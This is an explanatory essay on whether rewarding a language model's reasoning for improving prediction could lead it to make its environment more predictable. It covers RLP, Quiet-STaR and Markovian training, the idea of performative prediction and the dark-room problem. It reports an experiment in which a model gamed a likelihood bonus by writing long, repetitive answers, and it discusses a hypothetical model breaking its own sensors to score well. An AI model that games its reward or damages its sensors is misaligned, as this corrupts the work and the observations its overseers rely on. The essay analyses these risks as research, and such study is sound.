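# Can reasoning rewarded for improving prediction learn to make the future easier to predict?

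## What does it mean for a reasoner to make the future easier to predict?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In some newer methods, the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts, and the developers reward the reasoning according to how much it improved the prediction. They hope the model will learn to think. But a predictor can score well either by understanding the world or, if it has some influence over the world, by making the world simpler. A reward for good prediction might therefore encourage a model to bring about text, replies or events that are dull and regular. Whether it does depends on details of the training that are easy to confuse with one another.

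### Scoring a prediction

The model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the model takes the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. To write text, the model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Training the model requires a measure of how well its probabilities fitted the token that actually came next in the training text.

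That measure is the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave an outcome beforehand. Since no probability exceeds 1, the log-likelihood is never above zero, and it equals zero only if the model was certain of the right token. Surprisal is minus the log-likelihood, so it is high when the model gave the outcome a low probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the example, "all" has a surprisal of 0.82 nats, and "that" would have had 2.53. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the surprisal of the passage is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

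Two coins show what the measure rewards. For a fair coin, each toss has a surprisal of 0.693 nats, whichever way it falls. A second coin lands heads 99% of the time. Someone who knows this incurs 0.010 nats for each head and 4.605 for the rare tail, which averages out at 0.056. These two averages, 0.693 and 0.056, are the entropies of the coins. Entropy is the average surprisal of a source for a predictor that knows its true probabilities, and no predictor can do better. Plenty can do worse. Someone who takes the biased coin for a fair one averages 0.693 nats instead of 0.056, and someone who takes the fair coin for the biased one averages 2.308. In general:

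average surprisal = entropy of the source + cost of the predictor's errors

Statisticians call the second term the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a predictor's average surprisal on coin tosses drops from 0.693 to 0.056 nats per toss, she may have discovered that a coin she thought fair is heavily biased, or she may have replaced a fair coin with a heavily biased one. Nobody could tell from the score which she did, because the saving is 0.637 nats per toss either way.

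In ordinary training, the model cannot change the text it has to predict, because each next token comes from a document that somebody has already written. If the model favours "the" and the document has "all", the training program discards the guess, puts "all" into the context and moves on to the following token. This practice is called teacher forcing, which Jurafsky and Martin define as always giving the model the correct history to predict from, whatever it would have written itself.

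### Thoughts and rewards

A chain of thought, or thought for short, is text that a model writes for itself before it predicts or answers. As in the loop just described, each token of the thought joins the context and shifts the probabilities of everything after it. Suppose a document contains the words "The train left at 9:40 and took 85 minutes, so it arrived at", followed by "11:05". A model that predicts the time immediately might give the right answer a probability of 0.1. If it first writes "9:40 plus an hour is 10:40, plus 25 minutes is 11:05", it might give 0.9, which raises the log-likelihood by about 2.2 nats. (These probabilities are invented.) *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) rewards thoughts for this sort of gain, measured against a version of the model that did not think. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines, among other rewards,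 the log-likelihood of a known correct answer after the thought, which is the same criterion that models learn from when they first train on bulk text.

Reinforcement learning can train a model without showing it good thoughts to copy. The model produces several attempts, a scoring rule assigns each a reward, and an update to the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) makes the attempts that scored well more probable. The usual algorithms for language models are policy-gradient methods. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their update multiplies the direction of change in the parameters that would make an output more likely by a number for how good the output was. The output becomes more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The number is commonly the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of a batch.

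Suppose the model writes four thoughts about the train, and the correct time gets log-likelihoods of −0.1, −0.5, −1.4 and −2.0 after them. The average is −1.0, so relative to it the thoughts score +0.9, +0.5, −0.4 and −1.0. The update makes the first two thoughts more likely and the other two less likely. The calculation doesn't depend on why a thought scored well. If one had somehow scored well by making what came next simpler, the update would have made that thought more likely too.

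### The forecaster and the host

A weather forecaster states a probability of rain each evening, and her score is the log-likelihood of the next day's weather. One evening she believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Her expected score is −0.611 if she says 70%, −0.765 if she says 90%, and −0.693 if she says 50%. She does best by reporting what she believes, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most work on such rules assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event, an assumption that McCarthy made explicit in 1956. The assumption is safe for rain, so the forecaster can improve her score only by forecasting better, for example by buying better instruments or thinking harder about the clouds.

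A party host scored by the same rule can also control what he has to predict. Before each item of the evening, he writes down the probability that it will be a song rather than a story. By custom, a fair coin decides, and as long as he follows the custom he cannot average less than 0.693 nats per item. But because he writes the programme, he can stop using the coin. If he makes 99 items in 100 songs and predicts accordingly, his average falls to 0.056. With only songs, it falls to zero. He can do this without learning anything about music or his guests. He could also improve his predictions as the forecaster does, for instance by noticing that guests who choose for themselves tend to want stories after dinner, but he doesn't need to do so to lower his average.

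Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the two routes learning and steering. Their subject is prediction that influences its own target, and they split the average loss of such a predictor (here, its average surprisal) as follows:

loss after deployment = loss under existing conditions + change in loss caused by the shift in conditions

Learning reduces the part of the prediction loss that comes from existing conditions, while steering acts on the part that comes from changing them. Under the old programme, the host's forecast of 99% songs would have given a loss of 2.308 nats per item, far worse than a forecast that admitted ignorance. The new programme, which he made to fit his forecast, changes the loss by −2.252, leaving 0.056.

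A predictor that influences outcomes does not always make them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. But when a traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. How a predictor uses its influence depends on how it is scored. According to *Performative Power* (2022), a firm that optimises its loss after deployment can choose to steer people "towards more predictable behavior". Influence also weakens the incentive to report honestly. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a prediction can affect the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes after making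 it. In the paper's toy simulations, this error was often larger than 5 to 10%.

A language model that is rewarded for how probable its own answer is, is in the same position as the host. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes such an experiment. The researchers were training a model to follow instructions, and they gave every response that earned a positive reward from an automatic checker a bonus for being likely according to a reference model. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so the probability of a typical token rose from about 22% to about 51%. The model achieved this by writing longer and more repetitive responses. Their average length went from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to make text easier to predict,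 as the host does, when it writes the text being scored. It doesn't show whether rewarding predictive thoughts gives a model the same opportunity, because the reward here was for the answer itself and not for a thought about text that somebody else had written.

### Three conditions for a dark room

A similar worry arose earlier in the study of the mind. Predictive processing is the theory that brains work by predicting their input and reducing the error. Sun and Firestone note in *The Dark Room Problem* that a creature can remove a mismatch by changing either its prediction or its surroundings. A creature that only tried to remove mismatches would seem to do best in a dark, silent room where nothing ever happens. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Defenders of the theory reply that surprise always depends on a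 creature's own expectations, and that most creatures do not expect to live in dark rooms.

Whatever the merits of that reply for animals, a training method gives a language model an incentive to make its own dark room if three conditions hold:

1. The model's thought or output can affect what it goes on to predict.
2. The reward is higher when what follows is predictable.
3. Training reinforces that link, so that outputs which made the future more predictable become more likely as a result.

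Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. The forecaster would score better in a desert, where it almost never rains, but she can't influence the weather, so her score gives her no reason to try. The host could have influence without a payoff if his reward were the margin by which he beats a rival predicting the same evening. An all-song programme wouldn't increase that margin if the rival found it just as easy to predict.

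Reinforcement can also fail because an update strengthens an output only for rewards that count towards it. In the standard formulation that Lambert gives, the return for an action is the sum of the rewards that follow, with each later reward multiplied once more by a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the host's opening speech makes the tenth item of the evening easy to predict, the reward for predicting that item better does nothing to make such speeches more common at a factor of 0, where only the immediate reward counts. At a factor of 1, which Lambert describes as normal practice when developers train language models on human feedback, that later reward counts in full, provided that the speech and the tenth item belong to the same episode of training. The model must also have happened to produce such a speech at some point, because a policy-gradient update works on outputs that the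 model sampled.

### Incentives and goals

The three conditions describe a training process, not what the trained model is trying to do, if anything. Training creates an incentive to steer when outputs that make the future easier to predict score better on average and the updates make those outputs more common. A model has a goal of steering when it chooses outputs because they make the future easier to predict, and would try other ways of doing this if its usual ones stopped working.

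People often assume that a model trained under an incentive has the corresponding goal. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about policy-gradient methods, argues strongly against expecting very capable models to optimise for reward. The form of the update gives this argument some support. The reward enters as a multiplier on a change in the parameters, and the model can complete its training without ever representing the reward. This doesn't rule out such a goal, but we need further evidence before saying that one has formed.

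To tell whether a reasoner aims to make the future predictable or only has a habit with that effect, we can rule out the habit and see what replaces it. Suppose two hosts have spent a year under the same bonus for accurate predictions, and both now put on only songs. When asked for an evening without songs, the first plans a varied programme of stories, and his predictions get worse. The second invites only guests known to tell the same story every time. Both responded to the incentive, but only the second behaves as though he is aiming for predictability. The repetitive answers in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* could reflect either a habit or an aim, since both would look the same in measurements of likelihood, length, repetition and quality. A reasoner could also have the aim without yet acting on it. A forecaster who cared only about her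 score would do nothing wrong while she had no way to change the weather, and her record would not show what she might do with a machine that could stop the rain.

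## How is reasoning rewarded for improving prediction?

Methods that train a model to write predictive thoughts start from the log-likelihood of some text that follows the thought:

likelihood reward = log p(following text | context, thought)

The vertical bar means "given", so p is the probability that the model assigns to the following text after reading both the context and the thought. Some methods subtract the score of a baseline predictor, q, which reads the context without the thought:

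likelihood-gain reward = log p(following text | context, thought) − log q(following text | context)

Suppose again that a thought about the 9:40 train raises the probability of "11:05" from 0.1 to 0.9. The likelihood reward is −0.11 and the gain is 2.20. If the baseline had already given the right time a probability of 0.95, the likelihood reward would still have been −0.11, but the gain would have been −0.05. So the gain shows whether the thought helped, while the likelihood reward can be high even for a thought that doesn't help, if the passage is easy to predict.

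Thinking can improve a real model's predictions because it gives the model more computation. It adds no evidence about the following text, since the model writes the thought from the context. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Quiet-STaR* that a perfect language model would gain nothing from thinking. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* that the network makes one pass of fixed depth for each token it produces. A model that can't add 85 minutes to 9:40 in one pass may be able to do it in twenty.

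### Quiet-STaR

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to write a thought after every token of ordinary web text. They built on STaR, an earlier method in which a model attempts questions with known answers and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. STaR needs a collection of questions, whereas Quiet-STaR can use any document. At each position in a document, the training went as follows:

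1. The model read the text up to that position and wrote several thoughts of a fixed length, each between two special tokens that marked its start and end.
2. It predicted the next token with the thought and without it. A small added network, the mixing head, decided how much weight the prediction with the thought should get, and the model blended the two.
3. The training program scored the blended predictions on several of the tokens that actually followed.
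4. It compared the scores of the different thoughts and made the better ones more likely.

Writing thoughts separately at every position would take far too many passes through the network, so the method extends all the thoughts at once, adding one token to each per pass. Each new token can draw on the text before its thought began and on that thought so far, but not on thoughts that started at other positions.

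At the start of training, the model has only continued text directly and has no practice in predicting after a thought, so its first thoughts make its predictions worse. The mixing head let the model give these thoughts little weight until they improved.

The researchers scored several tokens ahead because they wanted the reward to depend less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of what followed. Teacher forcing ensured that no thought could change the text it was scored on. The reward was:

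reward = log p(next n tokens | context, thought) − average over the thoughts at that position

Here p is the blended prediction. Thoughts are compared only with one another, not with a prediction made without a thought. The researchers also dropped negative rewards from the update, so a thought that scored below average had no effect, when it would normally have become less likely. They found that this made training more stable but acknowledged that it might introduce some bias. The model also continued to learn from ordinary next-token prediction.

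The researchers then tested the model on two sets of questions without training it on either. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Longer thoughts during training gave larger improvements. Thinking helped most with tokens that were hard to predict, as one would expect if the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. The scores are very low by present standards, but the experiment showed that a model can learn useful reasoning from a reward for predicting web text.

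### Markovian training

A predictor that sees both the context and the thought can ignore the thought. Viteri and colleagues prevented this by hiding the context. Their model reads a question and writes a thought, and then it has to predict the answer from the thought alone. A process is called Markovian when its future depends only on its present state, and here the thought is the state. The reward compares the trained model with an untrained copy that reads the same question and writes its own thought:

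reward = log p(answer | trained model's thought) − log p₀(answer | untrained model's thought)

Here p is the trained model's prediction and p₀ is the untrained copy's. A penalty discourages thoughts to which the untrained copy assigns low probability, to stop the model from developing a private code. Each update trains the model both to write more informative thoughts and to predict better from them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 36.1% to 79.9%.

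Hiding the question lowered accuracy. With otherwise identical training, a model that could still see the question while answering reached 63.3% on GSM8K. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it reached 68.7%, against 55.5% for the Markovian model. But the Markovian model depended more on what it had written. In a test on Wikipedia passages, each model read 200 tokens, wrote a 50-token thought, and predicted the next 100 tokens after the thought had been damaged. Damaging a fifth of the thought worsened the Markovian model's predictions by 0.24 nats more than the other model's, and damaging all of it worsened them by 0.98 nats more. The second gap is expected, because the Markovian model sees only the thought when it predicts. Tests with other models give better evidence. As training went on, thoughts written by Llama 3.1 8B also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and even GPT-2, a much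 smaller and older model, which would be unlikely if only Llama could interpret them.

### RLP

Researchers at NVIDIA published RLP in October 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Hatamizadeh and colleagues returned to ordinary documents and let the predictor see the context as well as the thought. They used the likelihood gain on a single token:

reward = log p(next token | context, thought) − log p_slow(next token | context)

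For each document, the training program picks one position at random. The model reads the text before it and writes 16 thoughts, each up to 2,048 tokens long, about what might come next. In one example, a news story about a school ornament competition breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The model reasons that the article is going through the contest's logistics, so the next sentence will probably say what the winners receive or how their ornaments will be displayed. The model then gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and a slowly updated copy of the model gives a probability to the same token without any thought.

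After each training step, the copy's parameters move a thousandth of the way towards the model's current parameters. The researchers feared that a frozen copy would fall too far behind the model for the comparison to be informative, and that a copy that kept pace would shrink the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

The update changes the probabilities of the tokens in the thoughts. It treats the reward as a fixed number and does not directly train the model to predict the next token. But the same network writes the thoughts and makes the predictions, so updating it to write different thoughts can also change its predictions. The researchers could score every token in a document, but they score only one because writing 16 long thoughts at each position would take too much compute. Even so, a training step took 2.25 times as long as a step of supervised training.

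The researchers applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, using a billion tokens of text. Its average score on a set of maths and science benchmarks rose from 30.32 to 36.03. The same model given ordinary training on the same text reached 30.85. All three versions then went through identical further training on worked solutions and on maths problems with checkable answers. Afterwards, the RLP version scored 42.51, the ordinarily trained one 39.90 and the original 39.34. In a separate comparison, ordinary training got 35 times as much text to make up for the computation RLP uses to generate thoughts. RLP still scored higher, at 43.36 compared with 38.04.

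On a partly trained 12-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, the average rose from 42.81 to 61.32. MMLU rose from 54.12 to 78.76, but AMC23, a set of competition maths problems, fell from 70.63 to 57.19. Such a large gain on a test of knowledge, after only 250 million tokens of training, probably partly reflects a change in how the model sets out its answers. In another experiment, the team limited the small model's output during training to 64 tokens, and it afterwards solved 1% of the problems in MATH500, compared with 48.45% before RLP. So the training can greatly change how a model writes on a test, as well as how well it reasons.

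The small model's average surprisal on Wikipedia articles is a more direct measure of prediction. It fell from 1.77 to 1.50 nats per token, so RLP did improve the model's prediction of text it had no part in writing.

### Why the no-thought score cancels

The score without a thought looks like the heart of RLP, since it turns a likelihood into a gain. But it has no effect on which thoughts the training reinforces. The model's 16 thoughts all concern the same position, so one no-thought score serves for all of them. Write S for the log-likelihood of the true token after a particular thought, and B for the no-thought score. The reward is S − B. The update then subtracts the average reward of the group, which is the average of S minus the same B:

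(S − B) − (average S − B) = S − average S

The four thoughts about the train from the previous section show this in numbers. The table treats "11:05" as one token.

| | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood after the thought | −0.10 | −0.50 | −1.40 | −2.00 |
| Gain if the probability without a thought was 0.1 | +2.20 | +1.80 | +0.90 | +0.30 |
| Gain if the probability without a thought was 0.99 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −1.39 | −1.99 |
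| Gain minus group average, in both cases | +0.90 | +0.50 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

The update is the same whether the model would have given the right time a probability of 0.1 without thinking, in which case every thought helped, or 0.99, in which case every thought did harm. RLP also multiplies the last row by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of thoughts. This makes each thought's number equal to its score minus the average score of the others, which still doesn't depend on B.

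Hatamizadeh and colleagues discuss the case where every thought makes prediction worse. In their example, four thoughts have gains of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, and the model is equally likely to write any of them. One update raises the probability of the least harmful thought from 25% to 29.3%, and the expected gain goes from −0.550 to −0.528. They argue that this is the correct behaviour, because the update shifts probability away from worse thoughts. They are right about the arithmetic, but the model can't learn from such updates that it would predict better without thinking, because it has to write at least one token of thought and the training program compares thoughts only with other thoughts.

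The cancellation is a special case of a general fact about policy-gradient methods, that subtracting a number from the reward doesn't change the average update if the number doesn't depend on the thought. The probabilities of all possible thoughts add up to 1, so they can't all rise together, and the number's effects on different thoughts cancel out. Usually they cancel only on average over many samples, but in RLP they cancel exactly in every group.

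Other training steps could make the no-thought score matter again, but the algorithm that Hatamizadeh and colleagues publish has none of them. Such a step might discard thoughts with a negative gain, much as Quiet-STaR discards thoughts that fall below the group average. It might also give more weight to positions where thinking had helped, or skip positions where it hadn't. The published algorithm picks positions at random, uses every thought and gives every group equal weight. It limits how far one update can shift a token's probability, but that limit depends on the advantage, which no longer contains B. The code could not be used to check this further when the paper came out. In late September 2025 the public repository was 19.5 kilobytes, and a reader on Hugging Face complained that it held only a licence and a PDF.

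The researchers tested four settings for how slowly the no-thought copy follows the model. If they ran the algorithm as published, the four runs should have differed only by chance, because the copy influences training only through B, and B cancels. The benchmark averages were 38.82, 39.21, 39.54 and 39.20, which the researchers interpreted as a curve with its peak at their chosen setting. If the differences are instead due to chance, the spread of 0.7 points is a rough measure of how much these averages vary from run to run. RLP's gain of 5.7 points is well outside that range.

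For the same reason, the slow copy can't guard against reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not intend), though doing so is one of the stated purposes of its lag. Any protection RLP has comes from scoring thoughts on real text.

In Markovian training, the comparison with the untrained model cancels too. Viteri and colleagues fill each training batch with copies of a single question and compute the untrained model's score once per batch, so it shifts every reward by the same amount. They then subtract the batch average from the rewards, which removes the shift, and divide by the standard deviation, which the shift doesn't affect. Quiet-STaR, RLP and Markovian training therefore all rank thoughts by the likelihood of what follows, relative to other thoughts in the same context.

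The party host gains nothing from an all-song programme if he is rewarded for his margin over a rival whose score also responds to his choice. RLP's likelihood-gain reward lacks this protection against making the future easier to predict, because the no-thought baseline's score is the same whichever thought the model writes. This does no harm while the next token comes from a dataset, since the model can't make that token easier to predict. Anyone who used the same formula where the model could influence what came next would have to check whether the baseline's score changed with the model's output.

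### Rewarding exact matches

A few months before RLP, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training, which also makes a model think before it predicts the next token. The model must commit to a prediction, and it gets a reward of 1 if that prediction exactly matches the beginning of the true continuation and ends where one of the continuation's tokens ends. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

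This reward is closely related to the likelihood reward, although it isn't defined in terms of probabilities. If the model samples its prediction of the next token, the average reward for a thought is the probability of the true token after that thought. The likelihood reward uses the logarithm of this probability instead. Suppose that one thought raises the probability of the true token from 0.001 to 0.1 and another raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. The exact-match reward rises on average by 0.099 for the first thought and 0.4 for the second, about four times as much. The likelihood reward rises by 4.6 nats for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the first gains nearly eight times as much. Exact matches also give the model little to learn from when it assigns the true token a low probability. If eight attempts each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching, all eight will usually fail and get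 the same reward, which gives the update no basis for favouring any of them.

To suit the reward, Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on the text of competition maths problems and solutions, leaving out tokens that a smaller model could easily predict. On the easiest of three test sets, the large model initially picked the right next token 3.31% of the time when it thought first and 41.60% of the time when it didn't. After training, it reached 45.11% with thinking. Most of the improvement came from learning to do an unfamiliar task, but the model also ended up 3.5 percentage points above its original accuracy without thinking. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

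Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When both used the same documents, RLP averaged 43.35 and Reinforcement Pre-Training 41.69, even though Reinforcement Pre-Training got rewards at many more positions. When the researchers matched the computation and the number of scored tokens, RLP averaged 42.86 and Reinforcement Pre-Training 35.68. These results favour rewarding the likelihood gain, but the researchers designed RLP themselves and tested a small model that had not yet learned to reason. Rewarding exact matches should work worst on such a model, because a model that seldom predicts the right token seldom gets a reward.

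### Reference answers

In 2026, researchers applied the same idea to questions with known answers. The model reads a question and writes a thought, and the reward is the log-likelihood of the reference answer given the question and the thought. The method doesn't need a program to check the model's own answer, so it also works for proofs and essays, which programs can't easily check.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* splits the update for this reward into two parts. The first makes a thought more or less likely depending on how the reference answer's score after it compares with the average score after the other thoughts for the same question. The second trains the model directly to predict the reference answer after the thought. RLP presents its reward as a gain over the score without a thought, rather than as a plain likelihood, but the no-thought score cancels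 when thoughts are compared. The two methods therefore treat thoughts alike, and differ in that RLP leaves out the direct training.

The Meta team trained separate models with this log-likelihood reward, with the probability of the reference answer, and with ordinary checks for correctness. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.1% before training when it always gave its most probable answer. Its score rose to 43.3% with the log-likelihood, 44.2% with the probability and 42.7% with the checks. When the model instead sampled its answers at random according to their probabilities, the log-likelihood version fell to 34.7%, while the other two stayed at about 41%.

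The logarithm accounts for the difference. A model rewarded by probability loses almost no reward if it lowers the right answer's probability from 1% to zero, but under a log-likelihood reward the loss has no limit. Training on log-likelihoods therefore teaches a model to keep some probability on every plausible answer. This makes the model less accurate when it samples an answer from those probabilities, but it makes the reference answers much less surprising, with an average surprisal of 0.79 nats per token, compared with 2.63 for the model trained on checks.

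For long answers, the reward is usable only if it is the logarithm of the answer's probability. If a model gives each token of a 200-token proof a probability of 0.4, the whole proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰, and no thought can raise that enough to register as a reward. The log-likelihood is about −183 nats, and a better thought can raise it noticeably. In the Meta team's experiments, using the probability of the whole answer as the reward failed on long proofs. Training on the log-likelihood did as well as supervised training without thoughts, but no better, and the thoughts shrank to almost nothing.

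All these methods give a whole thought one score, although parts of it may have been useless. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, try to divide the credit among its tokens. They start from the log-likelihood of the reference answer, as the Meta team did. Then they show the model the answer, compute the probability of each token in the reasoning it already wrote, and compare this with the token's probability under the original model, which hasn't seen the answer. Tokens that fit the answer relatively well get more credit, and the others get less. They limit this adjustment so that it can't change whether the thought as a whole is rewarded or penalized.

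Piao and Park tested the method on Qwen2.5 models. Over seven maths and science benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 28.76%. Checking answers raised this to 31.48%, the likelihood reward alone to 31.49%, and the likelihood reward with divided credit to 33.97%. More than half of that last improvement comes from AMC23, where the score rose from 20% to 30%, which is four more correct answers on a test of only 40 problems. On four tests of general knowledge, the likelihood reward scored higher than checking answers even without divided credit (36.37% against 34.56%).

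## Can a thought change the text it is scored on?

Quiet-STaR, RLP and Markovian training all reinforce the thoughts after which the model gives the following text the highest probability. If that text comes from a dataset, no thought can change it. In an example from Zelikman and colleagues, the model had read a web page about proofs as far as "The first of these tends to" and wrote the thought "in some sense - to be the more difficult". The next words on the page were "trickiest for students". The thought helped because it was close in meaning to those words. When the text is fixed, a thought can earn reward only by improving the prediction, and that improvement has a limit.

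### The most a thought can gain

Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove a simple identity about RLP's reward. Take a fixed context and a fixed thought, and average the gain over the tokens that might come next in the data, each weighted by its true probability. Then:

average gain = average surprisal without the thought − average surprisal after the thought

These average surprisals are called cross-entropies because the outcomes come from the data's probabilities and the predictions from the model's. The average reward is the difference between two cross-entropies because the reward is the difference between two log-likelihoods, the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, and an average log-likelihood is minus an average surprisal.

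A limit on the gain follows from splitting each average surprisal into entropy and error, as with the two coins. Both predictors face the same text, so the entropy is the same for both and cancels:

average gain = (entropy + error without the thought) − (entropy + error after the thought) = error without the thought − error after the thought

Neither error can be negative, so the average gain can't exceed the first error, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the baseline. A thought reaches this limit only if the model's probabilities are exactly right after the thought.

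Suppose an archive of weather reports contains the words "Tomorrow will be" many times, followed by "wet" in 70% of cases and "dry" in 30%. A baseline that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average surprisal of 0.693 nats. The entropy is 0.611 nats, so no thought can gain more than 0.082 nats on average. A thought that raises the probability of "wet" to 70% achieves this maximum gain. A thought that raises it to 90% gives an average surprisal of 0.765 nats, a loss of 0.072 from the baseline.

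The limit applies to averages, so a thought can exceed it on a single report. When the next word is "wet", the overconfident thought gains 0.588 nats and the accurate one gains 0.336. RLP compares thoughts on one token at a time, so it would favour the overconfident thought in 70% of cases. But when the next word is "dry", the overconfident thought loses 1.609 nats and the accurate one loses 0.511. These larger losses outweigh the more frequent gains, so over many documents training favours the accurate thought.

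Nobody knows the true probabilities of words in ordinary writing, so we can't calculate the limit for a real dataset. But the limit helps explain why thinking in Quiet-STaR mainly improved predictions of difficult tokens. Zelikman and colleagues point out that after "the person is run-", a well-trained model already expects "ing", so there is almost no error for a thought to remove. Thinking wouldn't help predict a string of random letters either, because all of its high surprisal is entropy. A thought helps where the model's probabilities are wrong and more computation can correct them.

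The entropy cancels only because the probabilities of the next token are the same whatever the model thinks. In an appendix, Hatamizadeh and colleagues derive this from teacher forcing. The next token comes from the data and the thought comes from the model, and each depends only on the preceding text. Given that text, the two are independent:

p(thought, next token | context) = p(thought | context) × p(next token | context)

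They then show that the average gain over all positions in a document equals the document's fall in surprisal per token. A thought can't worsen one prediction to make the next one easier, because the context at the next position contains only the document's own words, not the earlier thought.

The reward does encourage uniformity among the thoughts. The paper also shows that the average log-likelihood after separate thoughts can't exceed the logarithm of the average probability across those thoughts. If two equally likely thoughts give the true token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average log-likelihood is −1.204. A single prediction with the average probability, 0.5, would have a log-likelihood of −0.693, so this much disagreement lowers the score by 0.511 nats. Training may therefore make the thoughts less varied, but it doesn't change how varied the text is.

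### When an action changes the outcome

Now let the model choose an action that influences what comes next. The action could be a word, a question to a person or a command to a computer. Each action has its own set of possible outcomes, and the average surprisal splits in the same way as before:

average surprisal after an action = entropy of the outcomes after that action + predictor's error after that action

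On fixed text, the first term, the entropy, is the same for every thought, so it doesn't affect which thoughts training reinforces. Here it can differ between actions. The likelihood reward is minus the surprisal, so a one-nat drop in entropy raises it by one nat, as does a one-nat drop in error.

Suppose a model asks a person a question, and its reward is the log-likelihood it gave to the answer. If it asks what the person is thinking about, there are a thousand equally likely answers, and the model knows their probabilities exactly. Its average surprisal is 6.908 nats, all of it due to the entropy of the answer. If it asks whether it is raining, the answer is "no" 95% of the time, so the entropy is only 0.199 nats. Even if the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probabilities, its average surprisal is 0.693 nats. It therefore scores 6.2 nats better by asking about the rain, although the answer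 is less interesting and the model predicts it poorly. Further learning can't close the gap, because the model already predicts the answer to the first question as well as possible.

The error term still affects the reward. If a person answers a third question with the same odd phrase every time, the entropy is zero, but a model that gives the phrase a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.908 nats. Early in training, the reward therefore favours actions whose outcomes the model already predicts well. As the model learns what follows each action, its errors shrink and entropy accounts for more of the difference in reward between actions.

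A model can also lower the entropy term by gathering information, without making anything simpler. If it looks up a timetable before predicting when a train arrives, its surprisal falls, but the train arrives when it would have anyway. The entropy falls because it depends on the predictor's information, which the timetable adds to. A better score after an action could therefore come from gathering information or from steering the outcomes. To tell which, we would have to check whether the outcomes had changed.

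### Viteri's prediction and the replies

In 2023, Scott Viteri, who later developed Markovian training with colleagues, predicted that a language model in a certain kind of loop would act to make its surroundings more predictable. He made the prediction in the comments on his blog post *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, in which he argued that the training of a sufficiently capable AI matters more than its hardware and architecture, and imagined raising one like a human child. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that a model trained to predict what it saw and heard would behave very differently from a child. If its mother said "How are" and waited, the model would produce "you doing, my sweet child?", because that is how she would have finished the sentence.

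Viteri replied that a different arrangement of the model's input would avoid this. The input would have three labelled sections, for observations, states and actions:

1. The model receives an observation, such as the mother's question.
2. It writes a state, which summarises what it needs to remember, and an action.
3. When the next observation arrives, the training program starts a fresh context containing only the previous state.
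4. The program updates the model's parameters so that it would have predicted the new observation better from that state.

The state has the same role as the thought in Markovian training, where the text to be predicted comes from a dataset. Here, though, the next observation may depend on the model's last action. Viteri expected the model to choose actions that made the environment more predictable, so that the model "gets moved around by gradient descent less". Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its prediction loss.

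A commenter called tailcalled asked why the model would do that, since standard language-model training has no such effect. Tailcalled also asked whether, if it did, breaking its sensors would be the most straightforward way to make the environment predictable. Byrnes agreed about ordinary next-token training and gave an example. Viteri accepted that the proposal wasn't standard training, said that the gradient would act on the actions only indirectly, and called the result an empirical prediction that might be wrong.

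Tailcalled was right about the sensors. A broken sensor gives the same reading every time, so its readings have zero entropy, and once the model has learned the reading, its surprisal is zero too. No working sensor in a changing environment could score better. Whether a model would discover this depends on whether it can damage its sensors and whether it ever happens to try.

The question of why the model would act this way is harder. A small change in the parameters can affect the average score in a closed loop, meaning a setting in which the model's outputs affect what it is later asked to predict, in two ways:

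change in average score = effect of choosing different actions + effect of predicting better after each action

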